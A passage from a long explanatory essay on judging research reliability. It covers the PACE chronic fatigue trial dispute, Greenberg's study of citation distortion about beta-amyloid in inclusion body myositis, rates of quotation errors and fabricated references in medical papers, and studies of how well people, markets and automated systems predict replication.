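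The next such case is better documented. In June 2015 a patient asked for the averages and standard deviations behind a small graph of fitness results, a total of 32 numbers for four groups at four dates. The university refused, and the ICO's *Decision notice* (2016), dated 29 March, upheld the refusal. The university's argument was mostly about people it associated with the requester. The university had logged 37 requests about the trial since 2011, and the chief investigator, Peter White, had to deal with most of them. A moderator on a patients' forum had called such requests "our best weapon". Critics on Twitter used words like "rubbish" and "fraudulent", and the requester had made videos mocking the trial.

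The university also conceded that it had never had a request from this man before, that supplying the figures would not be onerous, and that the request did not necessarily lack a serious purpose. The man, a former mathematics teacher, replied that he had never used Twitter, couldn't answer for other people's behaviour, and would be among the first to say so if the data showed the therapies worked. The regulator accepted that he had genuine reasons, but it judged him part of a campaign to discredit the trial and held that the combined burden of all the requests made his vexatious.

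Alem Matthees, another patient, had more success. In March 2014 he asked for anonymised patient-level data. The university refused on grounds that included personal information and confidentiality, but did not call the request vexatious. In October 2015 the regulator rejected all of these grounds and gave the university 35 days to hand over the data (ICO, 2015). The university appealed and lost in August 2016. Retraction Watch's *UK tribunal orders release of data from controversial chronic fatigue syndrome study* reports that the tribunal split on whether anyone could identify the patients, with the majority calling it "an extremely remote possibility". In its response, Queen Mary University of London stressed that the vote was 2 to 1 and said it had argued for controlled, confidential access instead.

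The university had also argued that hostile campaigners might target the trial's participants. The tribunal found that the university's expert witness had "grossly exaggerated" the behaviour of activists, and that the only evidence was of one person heckling an investigator at a seminar.

Despite that finding, the researchers may still have had grounds for complaint. An earlier tribunal, in 2013, had described "deeply wounding personal criticisms" of people in the field, and someone wrote in a forum post of looking forward to "turning the screw" on the PACE investigators, whom they called fraudsters. By early 2019 Michael Sharpe, one of the trial's leaders, had announced he was giving up research on the illness because of abuse. The First-tier Tribunal's 2019 *Decision and Reasons* quotes the 2016 finding and sets it beside the researchers' account. The judges declined to decide exactly where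 the truth lay, but said that neither the charge of harassment nor the charge that researchers were using it to silence critics was "wholly without substance".

Patients' requests for information never fully established when and why the definitions changed. In 2018 another patient, John Peters, asked for the minutes of the group that planned the analysis. The university refused the request as vexatious, and the First-tier Tribunal's *Decision* (2019) dismissed his appeal.

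### The ten red flags

In January 2016, between the two rulings on the Matthees data, Lewandowsky and Bishop published their list of ten red flags in *Nature*, under the title *Don't let transparency damage science*. They intended the flags to help distinguish healthy debate from poor research practice and from campaigns that pose as scientific inquiry. They cautioned that no single flag was conclusive, but said that several together should influence how scientists and universities respond. Bishop later co-wrote the nine questions about the wireless-radiation article.

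Lewandowsky and Bishop were worried about endless requests for information, complaints to researchers' employers, online abuse and distorted accounts of findings. Well-funded campaigns had used these methods against climate and tobacco researchers, and the pair wrote that some hard-line opponents of research on chronic fatigue syndrome had used them with less money. Peters later cited the article to the regulator as an example of how campaigners against PACE had been demonised.

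Warren Pearce and colleagues replied in *Nature* that Lewandowsky and Bishop had given no evidence for how they chose the flags. Nobody had measured the flags' diagnostic value, which would mean counting how often sound critics also send repeated requests, complain to journals or lose their tempers. PACE suggests that they do so fairly often. When *Psychological Medicine* received 15 letters attacking the recovery paper, its editor doubted that all of them were independent, because several arrived on successive days and made the same points. This could be a sign of coordination, but 15 people who each compared the recovery paper with the protocol would also have made the same points.

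Gelman, the statistician who had puzzled over how the wireless-radiation article got published, thought the flags should apply to researchers as well. The PACE team does poorly by that standard because its members changed their definitions after collecting the data and their university refused a patient's request for 32 numbers.

### The defence and the rejoinder

Three of the investigators, Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), replied to the reanalysis in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*. They deny changing the main outcomes, arguing that these were fatigue and physical function in both 2007 and 2011 and that only the scoring changed. They say they changed the scoring on statistical advice, with the approval of the trial's oversight committees, before anyone had analysed the data. A review by the Health Research Authority, which regulates health research in England,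 confirmed the timing. The protocol partly supports them, since it names the two scales as the main outcomes, but it also defines how to decide whether a patient has improved on each, and they dropped those definitions.

They prefer their later definition of recovery because its rates fit other studies and their own clinical experience. They add that even by the old definition, recovery was about twice as common with the two therapies. On the rounded figures, this is right for behaviour therapy (7% against 3%) but too high for graded exercise (4% against 3%).

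Their best argument against bias is that pacing did worst of the three treatments, even though before treatment patients found it more credible than behaviour therapy and about as credible as graded exercise. If patients had simply given higher ratings to treatments they believed in, pacing should have done well.

Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial*, write that the investigators treat a protocol as a preliminary plan open to improvement, whereas they themselves treat it as a contract that researchers should break only in extremely unusual circumstances. They therefore argue that a committee's approval is not enough to justify a change. They also object to loosening a definition because the results disagree with earlier studies, since this makes a trial "an exercise in belief confirmation". On bias, they answer that patients'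 initial expectations matter less than what therapists and manuals told them during treatment, and that only the behaviour-therapy and graded-exercise groups heard that their treatment was effective.

The two sides also interpret the long-term results differently. About two and a half years after patients entered the trial, the groups no longer differed. The investigators say comparing the groups was no longer fair by then, because many control patients had since had one of the therapies. They prefer to compare each group with its own earlier scores, and by that measure the gains lasted. Wilshire and colleagues looked only at patients who had received no further therapy and still found no difference between the groups. Neither analysis settles the question, because the patients who chose more treatment were somewhat sicker.

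Both sides had beliefs at stake. Wilshire and Kindlon say that the investigators were firmly convinced from the start that thoughts and behaviour sustain the illness, and that they themselves began as sceptics who feared a false positive would harm patients. A reader looking for campaigners would worry about who wrote the reanalysis. The group included Kindlon, of the Irish ME/CFS Association; Matthees, who had won release of the data; and Robert Courtney, who had lost an earlier tribunal case over them, as well as a professor of biostatistics at Columbia University. The group's prior views may well explain why they chose the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, but can't explain the improvement rates, which the investigators had calculated themselves.

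### What happened to the treatments

Official advice had begun to change before the reanalysis appeared. In 2016 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality downgraded its conclusions about both therapies. The larger change came in Britain. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, had recommended both therapies since 2007. NICE postponed its new guideline in August 2021 after objections from medical bodies and published it that October. It told doctors not to offer programmes with fixed increases in exercise, including graded exercise therapy. Doctors could still offer behaviour therapy to patients who wanted help managing their symptoms, but not as a cure. NICE's reviewers rated the evidence for graded exercise, from PACE and other trials, low or very low in quality.

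The investigators have not conceded. In 2023 White and dozens of colleagues published a paper alleging eight anomalies in how NICE had handled the evidence, and NICE defended its methods in the same journal. NICE's advice against graded exercise was still in force in July 2025, when the British government published a plan for ME that promised better training for health staff. A month later DecodeME, a large genetic study, reported eight regions of the genome where people with the illness tend to differ from others. This finding makes a purely behavioural explanation harder to defend, though it does not show directly whether any therapy works.

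### The signs an outsider could have used

Someone with no medical training who came to this dispute in 2013 would have seen angry critics, some of them abusive, who wrote in groups, sent dozens of requests for information and had a personal stake in the answer. The investigators had university posts, a large randomised trial, peer-reviewed papers in leading journals and the approval of oversight committees. Almost every sign visible at a glance favoured the investigators, and would have misled the reader about the recovery rate.

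Readers needed no knowledge of the illness to see that something was wrong with the changed outcome. The university had paid publishers to make all the trial's papers free to read, so anyone could compare the protocol with the recovery paper, in which the investigators even stated that they had changed three thresholds. Whatever their sympathies, readers would have needed perhaps ten minutes to find the recovery threshold of 85 in the protocol, the threshold of 60 in the recovery paper, and the entry limit of 65 in both.

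A changed outcome is not strong evidence of bias by itself, because many trials have one. For their COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found misreported outcomes in 58. The PACE change was informative because it came after the data were collected, made recovery easier to reach, and set the threshold for recovery below the threshold for being ill enough to take part.

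The check discredits the claim that a fifth of patients recover, but it would not have shown whether the therapies help anyone. Patients still rated themselves modestly better, and to judge whether that gain was real, the reader would have needed to know about the walking test, the step test and the effects of unblinded treatment. The step-test results did not appear until 2015, and when a patient asked for the exact figures, the university called the request vexatious.

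## A medical claim traced through its citations

In the PACE dispute, angry patients kept pointing to the documents that mattered, and those documents were free to read. Most medical claims reach readers as a sentence with a reference after it, and nobody is objecting. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one such claim back through the papers that had repeated it.

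The claim concerns inclusion body myositis, a rare muscle disease that generally begins after age 45 and gradually weakens the thighs and fingers. No treatment changes its course. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta-amyloid, a protein best known for injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and are damaged by it. At least 200 journal articles had presented this belief as likely or established, and it influenced which treatments researchers tested.

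### The map of citations

Greenberg, a Harvard neurologist, searched PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers, for papers that might mention muscle disease together with beta-amyloid, its precursor protein or the precursor's genetic transcript. Of the 766 papers he found, 242 discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. These contained 675 citations on the point. He noted whether each citation supported the belief or cast doubt on it, and a colleague checked the data he had extracted from 17% of the papers.

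Only some of the 242 papers were primary studies, in which researchers examined patients' muscle for the molecules. Four primary studies, all from Valerie Askanas's laboratory, supplied most of the support. Two of them probably described mostly the same data. Greenberg's main technical complaints were that the researchers had not reported how many fibres were affected, and that their reagents could not distinguish beta-amyloid from its precursor.

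Six other primary studies weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more studies came from Askanas's own laboratory. In one, the researchers found the precursor in regenerating fibres in every other muscle disease they examined. In the other, they found that macrophages, immune cells that invade damaged muscle, make beta-amyloid in all the inflammatory muscle diseases, so the protein need not come from the muscle fibres.

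| | Supporting the claim | Against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Primary studies compared | 4 | 6 |
| Share of the 214 citations to those studies | 94% | 6% |
| Citations to them from animal and cell experiments | 31 | 1 |
| All citations in the network | 636 | 21 |
| Chains of citations by 2007 | 220,553 | 28 |

The supportive studies received about 50 citations each on average, and the critical studies about two. The supportive studies were slightly older (1992 and 1993, against 1993 to 1995), but this small difference in age is a poor explanation for a gap of more than twenty to one that lasted over a decade, even though researchers tend to credit whoever reported something first.

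The number of chains is less impressive than it looks. If one review cites four studies and ten later papers cite the review, those 14 citations create 40 chains from a later paper back to a study. Any popular claim, true or false, will produce a large number of chains this way.

### Bias, amplification and invention

Greenberg sorted the distortions he found into three kinds. One, *citation bias*, is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Askanas's group cited other primary studies of beta-amyloid 104 times but never cited its own macrophage study, which suggests that the neglect depended on what a study had found rather than who had done it.

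Researchers who bred mice to overproduce the precursor protein also cited selectively. In 2006 one team justified its mice as a model of inclusion body myositis by citing a 1993 report that the precursor's transcript was unusually abundant in that disease. The team left out a 1994 paper from the same laboratory that found the transcript in other muscle diseases too. On that evidence, the mice were no better a model of inclusion body myositis than of any other disease in which muscle regenerates.

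None of this requires dishonesty. Dorothy Bishop, one of the two critics of the wireless-radiation article, gives an example from her own work in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*. She used to cite three twin studies in her talks on children's language disorders. For a year or two she failed to mention a fourth with very different results, even though she had collaborated with its authors. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review.

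*Amplification* is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold and the number of supportive citation chains rose 777-fold. One review from 2001 lay on 63% of these chains, and four reviews, all from Askanas's group, lay on 95%, compared with 8% for four other papers chosen at random. A doctor who wanted a quick overview would naturally have started with a review, which would have either left out the contrary findings or described one of them as confirmation.

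Greenberg uses *invention* to mean several ways of creating a fact by citation. Askanas and colleagues suggested in 1992 that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. By 2006 other authors were citing that paper for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before the other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting this idea about timing, nine of which led to papers that contained nothing on the subject. Some authors also cited conference abstracts in a way that made them look like full peer-reviewed papers.

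The case he calls citation diversion is probably the easiest to recognise. A French team looked for beta-amyloid and its precursor in five patients and found none in three of them and traces in a "few fibres" of the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the claim. Over the next ten years, those citations led to 7,848 chains of supportive citations.

Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health under freedom of information law, and eight contained citation bias or invention. One applicant justified a focus on beta-amyloid by stating as fact that its precursor accumulates early, citing two papers that had presented this as a hypothesis or a likelihood.

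These papers lacked most of the warning signs that readers look for. They were polite, gave references and appeared in respected journals, so looking up the publisher would not have helped. They left out the contrary data rather than dismissing them with a sneer. According to Greenberg, nobody ever published a rebuttal of the six critical studies. He suspects that many authors had never heard of those studies and were joining what economists call an information cascade, in which people reasonably trust the prevailing view and so make it look stronger to the next person.

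Greenberg's study has weak points. He chose the claim himself, so the study cannot show how many medical claims have a similar history. He had to judge whether sentences "supported" a belief, and he was not disinterested, because he had published on the same disease. In his simulation, every author who supported the claim also cited the equivalent contrary evidence, and five of the six neglected studies became leading authorities in the network. That is close to what anyone would expect after giving them so many extra citations.

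### Whether the claim was true

Greenberg mapped how papers cited the claim but did no experiments to test it. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) later reviewed the evidence on both sides in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*. The evidence against the claim included a survey of the proteins in patients' muscle that detected no fragments of beta-amyloid, although the technique may not have been sensitive enough. Other researchers had seen beta-amyloid inside the compartments that muscle cells use to recycle waste, more often in these patients than in comparison groups, which supported the claim. The reviewers also counted as support the 2006 mouse experiment whose rationale Greenberg had criticised, because the mice with more beta-amyloid had developed worse muscle disease. On balance, they thought that inflammation probably comes first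 and the protein deposits follow.

Specialists have mostly moved in that direction. *272nd ENMC international workshop* (Lilleker, Naddaf and colleagues, 2024) reports that an expert meeting called the mechanism "so far unresolved" but saw more evidence that inflammation drives the degeneration than the reverse. For diagnosis, the pathologist who proposed a minimum set of stains chose the protein p62, or either of two alternatives, and left out beta-amyloid. The weaker claim, that some beta-amyloid is present, has lasted better. Lilleker, Hodgson and colleagues (2019), in *[18F]Florbetapir positron emission tomography*, reported finding amyloid in patients' muscle with a scanning method, and the introduction to *Monomethylation of cytosolic 5′-nucleotidase 1A affects its recognition*, a laboratory paper from 2026, still lists beta-amyloid among the typical deposits. The belief had far more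 authority in 2007 than its evidence justified, but part of it may still be right.

### How often a source fails to support the sentence

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) estimates how common such faults are across medicine. It pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations in medical texts against their sources. It found that 16.9% of citations were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% had major errors, meaning the source did not support the statement at all. Error rates have not improved since researchers began measuring them in the 1980s.

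In a typical study of this kind, two people take a sample of references from published articles and compare each source with the sentence that cites it. They ignore misspelled names and wrong page numbers. An early study classed as a major error the claim that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, because the cited sources never mentioned the syndrome. Writing "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients was a minor error. Many studies also count it as an error to cite a review for a finding from a primary study, and such secondary citations made up about 5% of the total. Agreement between checkers was good where it was reported.

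Error rates vary widely across the pooled studies, and a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Part of the variation comes from how studies calculate the rate. Authors cite each source for about 1.6 statements on average, so dividing errors by the number of references gives a higher rate than dividing by the number of statements. Baethge and Jergas adjusted for this where they had to. The adjusted studies averaged 12.7% and the others 21.5%, so the pooled figure may be a little low.

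Some researchers instead start with one paper and grade every text that cites it. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* grades 50 texts that cite a 2020 paper on folic acid, with separate labels for selective citation, claims that don't appear in the source, and findings reported backwards. Baethge and Jergas left out studies of a single source because researchers may pick one they already know is misquoted.

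If 8% of citations contain major errors, a paper that cites its sources 60 times will have about five. A critic who checks ten citations in an average paper has a 57% chance of finding at least one, so finding one is weak evidence against the paper unless its argument depends on the sentence containing that citation. Nobody in this research compared papers whose conclusions held up with papers whose conclusions did not, so we don't know how well a bad citation predicts a wrong conclusion.

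The 16.9% also excludes the worst problem Greenberg found, selective citation. An author who accurately cites four supportive studies and omits six critical ones will pass a check that compares each sentence with its source.

### References that do not exist

Readers can no longer assume that a cited paper exists. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. Publishers had taken no action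 on 98.4% of those papers.

The rise coincides with the spread of language models, but Practical Neurology notes that the audit could not determine the cause, which might also include deliberate misconduct or paper mills (businesses that sell fake research). The audit probably also missed many cases, because it covered only references with a PubMed identifier. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, instead measured how far the share of untraceable references had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a large archive of journal articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of working papers in social science and law. For PubMed Central that meant about 8,140 invented references in one month, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in three years.

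Zhao and colleagues also found more untraceable references in manuscripts whose wording suggested heavy use of a language model, which makes the models a likely main cause. Most of the growth has come from papers with one or two bad references among many good ones, and papers in which at least half the references are untraceable remain rare. Journal review removes few invented references. In a set of biology preprints, 85.3% of them were still there in the published versions.

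In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the answers cited papers that do not exist. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. When a model named a real paper, it gave the right authors only about half the time, and when it got them wrong, it typically kept the first author and made up the rest. Far fewer invented references reach print, because authors use search tools, write most references themselves or catch the mistakes.

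A long, tidy reference list used to show that someone had at least looked the papers up. A writer can now produce one without opening any of them, so it no longer shows much care. An invented reference is good evidence that no author checked that entry, and a reader can usually detect one by searching for its title. But only one paper in 277 contains an invented reference, so most careless papers will pass that test.

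### Checking one claim

To test a medical claim properly, a reader has to find the primary study, check whether it measured the thing claimed, and look for contrary primary studies that the writer making the claim left out.

Finding the primary study may take more than one step, because the first reference often leads to a review. Even a citation of the primary study doesn't prove that the citing author read it. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* (2026) is about authors who learn of a paper through another paper but cite only the original. This habit can spread one person's misreading to many others.

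With the study in hand, the reader compares the sentence with what the researchers did. The claim that beta-amyloid deposits come before other muscle damage quickly fails this check. The 1992 paper behind it studied biopsies, each of which shows a muscle at one moment, and presented the timing only as a possibility. Baethge and Jergas describe this double-checking as "often straightforward". Nobody seems to have timed it, but ten minutes is a reasonable guess for checking one sentence against one free paper.

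Looking for missing studies takes longer and has no clear stopping point. Searching PubMed for the disease and the protein is free, as are the abstracts included in most entries. One neglected study was easy to spot because its 1995 title states that the inclusions react to a test for another protein "but not beta-amyloid". An hour of reading titles and abstracts might well have been enough to show that the evidence was divided, though Greenberg went through 766 papers to establish how divided it was.

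The other limit is access to the cited papers. When his article appeared, the *BMJ* listed 90 of the article's 308 references as free to read. An abstract will often reveal a contrary result, but the number of affected fibres may appear only in the full text. Even with the full text, a lay reader still needs a specialist to say whether the reagent could tell beta-amyloid from its precursor.

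## Guessing which studies will replicate

The researchers who counted bad citations did not know which papers had reached wrong conclusions. Replication projects give better evidence of this by testing published findings again with new data, keeping as close to the original methods as they can. Large projects test dozens or hundreds of findings, and outsiders can guess the results without influencing them.

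One of the largest projects in this area is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The New York Times (2026) reports that an official there wondered whether artificial intelligence could predict which studies to trust. Answering that required far more data on replications. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The typical replication had a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. A replication counted as successful if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, and 49% of the papers met that standard. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies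 and 0.10 in the replications.

### People without training

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, tested 233 people without a PhD in psychology on 27 studies from two earlier projects. They recruited participants through a paid online work platform, social media and a pool of first-year psychology students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. Participants read a few sentences describing a study's research question, method and main result, then said whether they expected it to replicate and how confident they were. One study, for example, had reported that people's well-being was lower after they compared themselves with a respected and well-liked person.

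With the description alone, participants were right 59% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have scored 52%, because 14 of the 27 studies had replicated. In another condition, the description also gave the Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the original data fit a real effect than no effect, and a phrase such as "moderate evidence" to interpret it. Accuracy rose to 67%. Participants said "yes" too often, but they had some ability to tell the studies that replicated from those that did not.

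As a group they did better than those scores suggest. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, a summary by the researchers, ranks the studies by the participants' average confidence across both conditions. Of the ten studies that people trusted most, nine replicated (the one about well-being did not). None of the four they trusted least did. Opinion was split on the other 13, of which five replicated. Strong collective trust was about eight times as common among findings that replicated (9 of 14) as among those that failed (1 of 13). That made it highly diagnostic here, but the ratio comes from 27 studies, and the researchers drew these groups after the outcomes were public.

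Hoogeveen (2022), in *To Believe or Not to Believe*, describes a paper in *Science* which reported that people who looked at a picture of Rodin's statue *The Thinker* became less religious than people who looked at a statue of a discus thrower. Lay people thought this finding was very unlikely to replicate, and it didn't replicate.

### Experts, markets and formulas

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. If the price ends at 70 cents, the traders as a group put the chance of replication at about 70%. *Predicting replicability* pools four projects in which researchers traded on a total of 103 findings.

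SCORE collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers in two ways. SciStarter's *Replication Markets* invited citizen scientists as well as scholars to trade in a market. In the other method, groups discussed each paper before estimating its chance of replicating. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with 37 replications. Given one finding that replicated and one that failed, each method rated the first as more likely to replicate about 76% of the time.

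Statistical models can do roughly as well. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained one on features of past studies, such as sample size, and tested it on a project whose results were not in the training data.

| Forecaster | Findings | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people, description only | 27 | 59% |
| Lay people, with strength of evidence | 27 | 67% |
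| Researchers' prediction markets | 103 | 73% |
| SCORE prediction market | 37 | 73% |
| SCORE discussion groups | 37 | 68% |
| Statistical model | 21 | 71% |

These percentages depend partly on the replication rate, which ranged from 36% to 62% in earlier projects. Where only 36% of findings replicate, always predicting failure is right 64% of the time. The gap between lay people and experts is also probably smaller than it looks in the table, because the lay figures are averages over individuals, whereas a market pools many people's opinions. As a group, the lay people were right on 13 of the 14 studies that did not divide them. If their verdicts on the other 13 had been no better than coin flips, they would still have scored about 72%, level with the markets. This comparison is slightly generous to lay people, since some of them had seen the Bayes factors.

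Experience may not add much either. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025) compared beginners with more experienced judges on claims from COVID-19 preprints, after both had used a structured procedure. Both groups did better than chance, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy.

Markets don't always do well either. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes. The correlation for survey answers was only 0.26, which could easily have been chance. They concluded that running the replication is much more informative than forecasting it.

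A more demanding test scores the forecast probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) applies this to 70 studies. Prediction markets scored 0.220, and a simple calculation from the original study's statistics scored 0.216. Traders were too optimistic about replication, as the lay participants had been. Neither score is far below 0.25, so most of the uncertainty about a typical study remains even with an expert market's forecast.

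### Automated forecasts

*Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* describes three SCORE AI systems that learned to imitate experts' assessments. None could distinguish the claims that replicated from those that didn't.

The Center for Open Science, which coordinated SCORE's replications, then opened a public contest in which teams could use language models or any other automated method. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Tyner, 2026) reports the results of its three rounds. In the first, on 132 claims, none of the ten teams beat the baseline score of 0.25, which comes from always predicting 50%. In the second, all 15 teams beat it, and about 78% of the claims that the programs rated highest replicated, against 33% of those they rated lowest. In the third, which finished in August 2026 and had only 41 usable claims, eight of 15 teams beat the baseline, and the corresponding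 rates were 61% and 29%. The programs were overconfident about the claims they rated highest. Tyner counts only each team's best-scoring entry, which makes the results look slightly better, but the gap between high-rated and low-rated claims in the last two rounds is real progress over SCORE's systems.

Adding trading programs to human prediction markets has not clearly improved forecasts of which studies will replicate. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) trained programs on 402 past replications and let them trade on 30 new ones whose results were not yet public. According to a review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, a market of programs alone predicted success for all 30. Markets that mixed people and programs predicted better than human-only markets in some fields and worse in others, but each field had only five studies, too few to show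 which kind of market is better.

### The features that carry information

Strength of evidence is the best-supported cue. It raised laypeople's accuracy by eight percentage points, and the calculation that matched the markets used almost nothing else. Altmejd and colleagues found that sample size, effect size and type of effect all helped to predict replication. Simple differences between groups replicated more often than interactions, in which one factor changes the influence of another. *Eleven years of student replication projects* reports that 49% of graduate students' replications succeeded, and that the strongest predictors were a large original effect and a design that tests the same people under every condition.

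The lay study suggests that how surprising a result is also helps predict whether it will replicate, since participants mostly had only their sense of what was plausible to go on. A reader should probably ask for more evidence behind a counterintuitive result, though a true but surprising discovery will look just as doubtful as a false one.

Citation counts are a poor guide to which studies will replicate. *Pandora's Box* summarises a comparison of papers from three replication projects, in which the papers that failed to replicate had been cited more than those that replicated. Greenberg's history of the muscle-disease claim shows one way that citations can accumulate without good evidence.

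A study's academic field was a poor guide to whether it would replicate, at least within the social sciences, which makes it hard to judge a claim by the reputation of its discipline. Success rates in SCORE ran from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education contributed only 13 papers and differences of this size could easily be chance. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* examined a wider range of possible predictors and found mostly weak ones. Human and machine forecasts had a median correlation of 0.23 with replication, and the typical correlation between measures of repeatability and other possible signs of credibility was 0.08.

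Few rules for trusting research have faced any such test. One online post, by a writer trained in economics, recommends trusting experiments over observational data, results that would lose practitioners money if wrong, and studies with high statistical power (a good chance of detecting a real effect). The writer says there is no empirical evidence for how well these rules work. The rule about power now has some support, since large samples and large effects both raise it. SCORE offers only a rough check on the rule about experiments. Replications succeeded 48% of the time with new data and 51% of the time with existing datasets, but the writer was worried about whether observational studies identify causes, which repeating them does not test. Nobody in these projects measured whether practitioners used the results.

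A commenter on the post used likelihood ratios to explain why statistical power matters. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a positive result is 16 times as likely when the effect is real. If the study has only a 20% chance of detecting it, the ratio falls to 4. This assumes that the researchers ran one test and would have reported either result. That assumption is generous, because about 90% of the results in a sample of papers that Tyner and colleagues examined were statistically significant.

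### Wording and tone

In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) collected 299 replications, 42% of them successful, and counted types of words in the original articles, controlling for topic, authors and statistics. Studies that replicated tended to have more numbers and quantities, longer sentences, and more words that express confidence, such as "all" and "total". Those that failed to replicate tended to be more abstract and more positive ("strong", "important"), to use "we" more, and to be written more often as a story, with a dilemma and then a resolution.

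Adding the text improved the model only slightly, from ranking a successful and a failed study correctly 70% of the time to 72%. It helped in only 70% of the team's random splits of the data. The team suggests that writers reveal their own doubts, intentionally or not. Some of the text's predictive value may still come from subject matter, since the words associated with failure included "round", "hand" and "weight", which sound more like objects or tasks in an experiment than a style of writing. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* raised a similar objection to an earlier model, whose scores varied with the number of nouns and names in a paper.

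Many people would treat confident language as a red flag, but here it was associated with successful replication. Hostility, the sign that figures most in public disputes, remains largely untested. Anger words were not among the features that distinguished studies that replicated from those that did not, but scientists rarely express hostility in a methods section, so this result provides little evidence about angry letters or press conferences. The study also used software to count words and did not test whether readers who know these patterns can use them to predict replication.

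### What replication leaves open

Replication results are an imperfect standard for scoring these guesses. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success to their replications and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed the data and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to judge firmly whether a finding replicated. Some guesses counted as wrong may therefore have been right, and no forecaster could score 100%.

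Most of the evidence also comes from psychology and related fields. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions*, a paper on biomedical experiments, warns that the known predictors explain only a modest amount and may not apply to other fields. Few of the findings are publicly contested. Hardly anyone has a stake in whether looking at a picture of a statue weakens religious belief, for example. People may judge contested claims less well when they dislike the result.

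A finding can also replicate and still be misleading, because the original study and the replication may share a flaw that makes both wrong about the cause. For example, a forecaster who predicted that the next observational study of hormone therapy would also find a benefit for heart disease would have done well, although the randomised trials found none.

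## Identical abstracts with opposite conclusions

The people guessing at replications mostly did not care about the answer. Readers who do care may find fault with a study because they dislike its conclusion. Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*. In five experiments with a total of 7,040 American adults, they showed people research summaries that differed only in what the researchers had supposedly found. "Cognitive chicanery" is their name for ways of dismissing a finding without engaging with its substance.

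### Complaints about the same study

In the first experiment, 397 people judged research abstracts presented to them as conference submissions. One abstract reported a survey of 1,278 people on how they respond to scientific evidence. According to the abstract, liberals and conservatives were equally willing to change their minds when the evidence suited their politics, but one side was much less willing when it did not. Some participants read that liberals were the less willing side, and the others read that conservatives were. Everyone then rated how clear the writing was and whether data could answer such a question.

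People tended to find the abstract less clear when it made the other side look good. The effect was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in ratings (a semipartial correlation of 0.23, squared). When 599 new participants read a reworked version, the correlation fell to 0.06, and Clark and colleagues concluded that this second experiment gave "virtually no evidence" that offence causes confusion. For the complaint that data could not answer the question, the correlation was 0.11 in both experiments, which is only about 1% of the variation.

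Three larger experiments gave stronger results. Their main abstract reported that either liberals or conservatives were the more intolerant group. In the largest, with 3,222 people, both sides agreed more with dismissive comments and reported less trust in science in general when the abstract criticised their own group. In the last, 2,020 people rated their agreement with ready-made comments on a seven-point scale. The table shows how many points higher their agreement was when the abstract called their own side the intolerant one, estimated for people one standard deviation to the left or right of the political midpoint.

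| Comment on the study | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| The writing is unclear | 0.31 | 0.67 |
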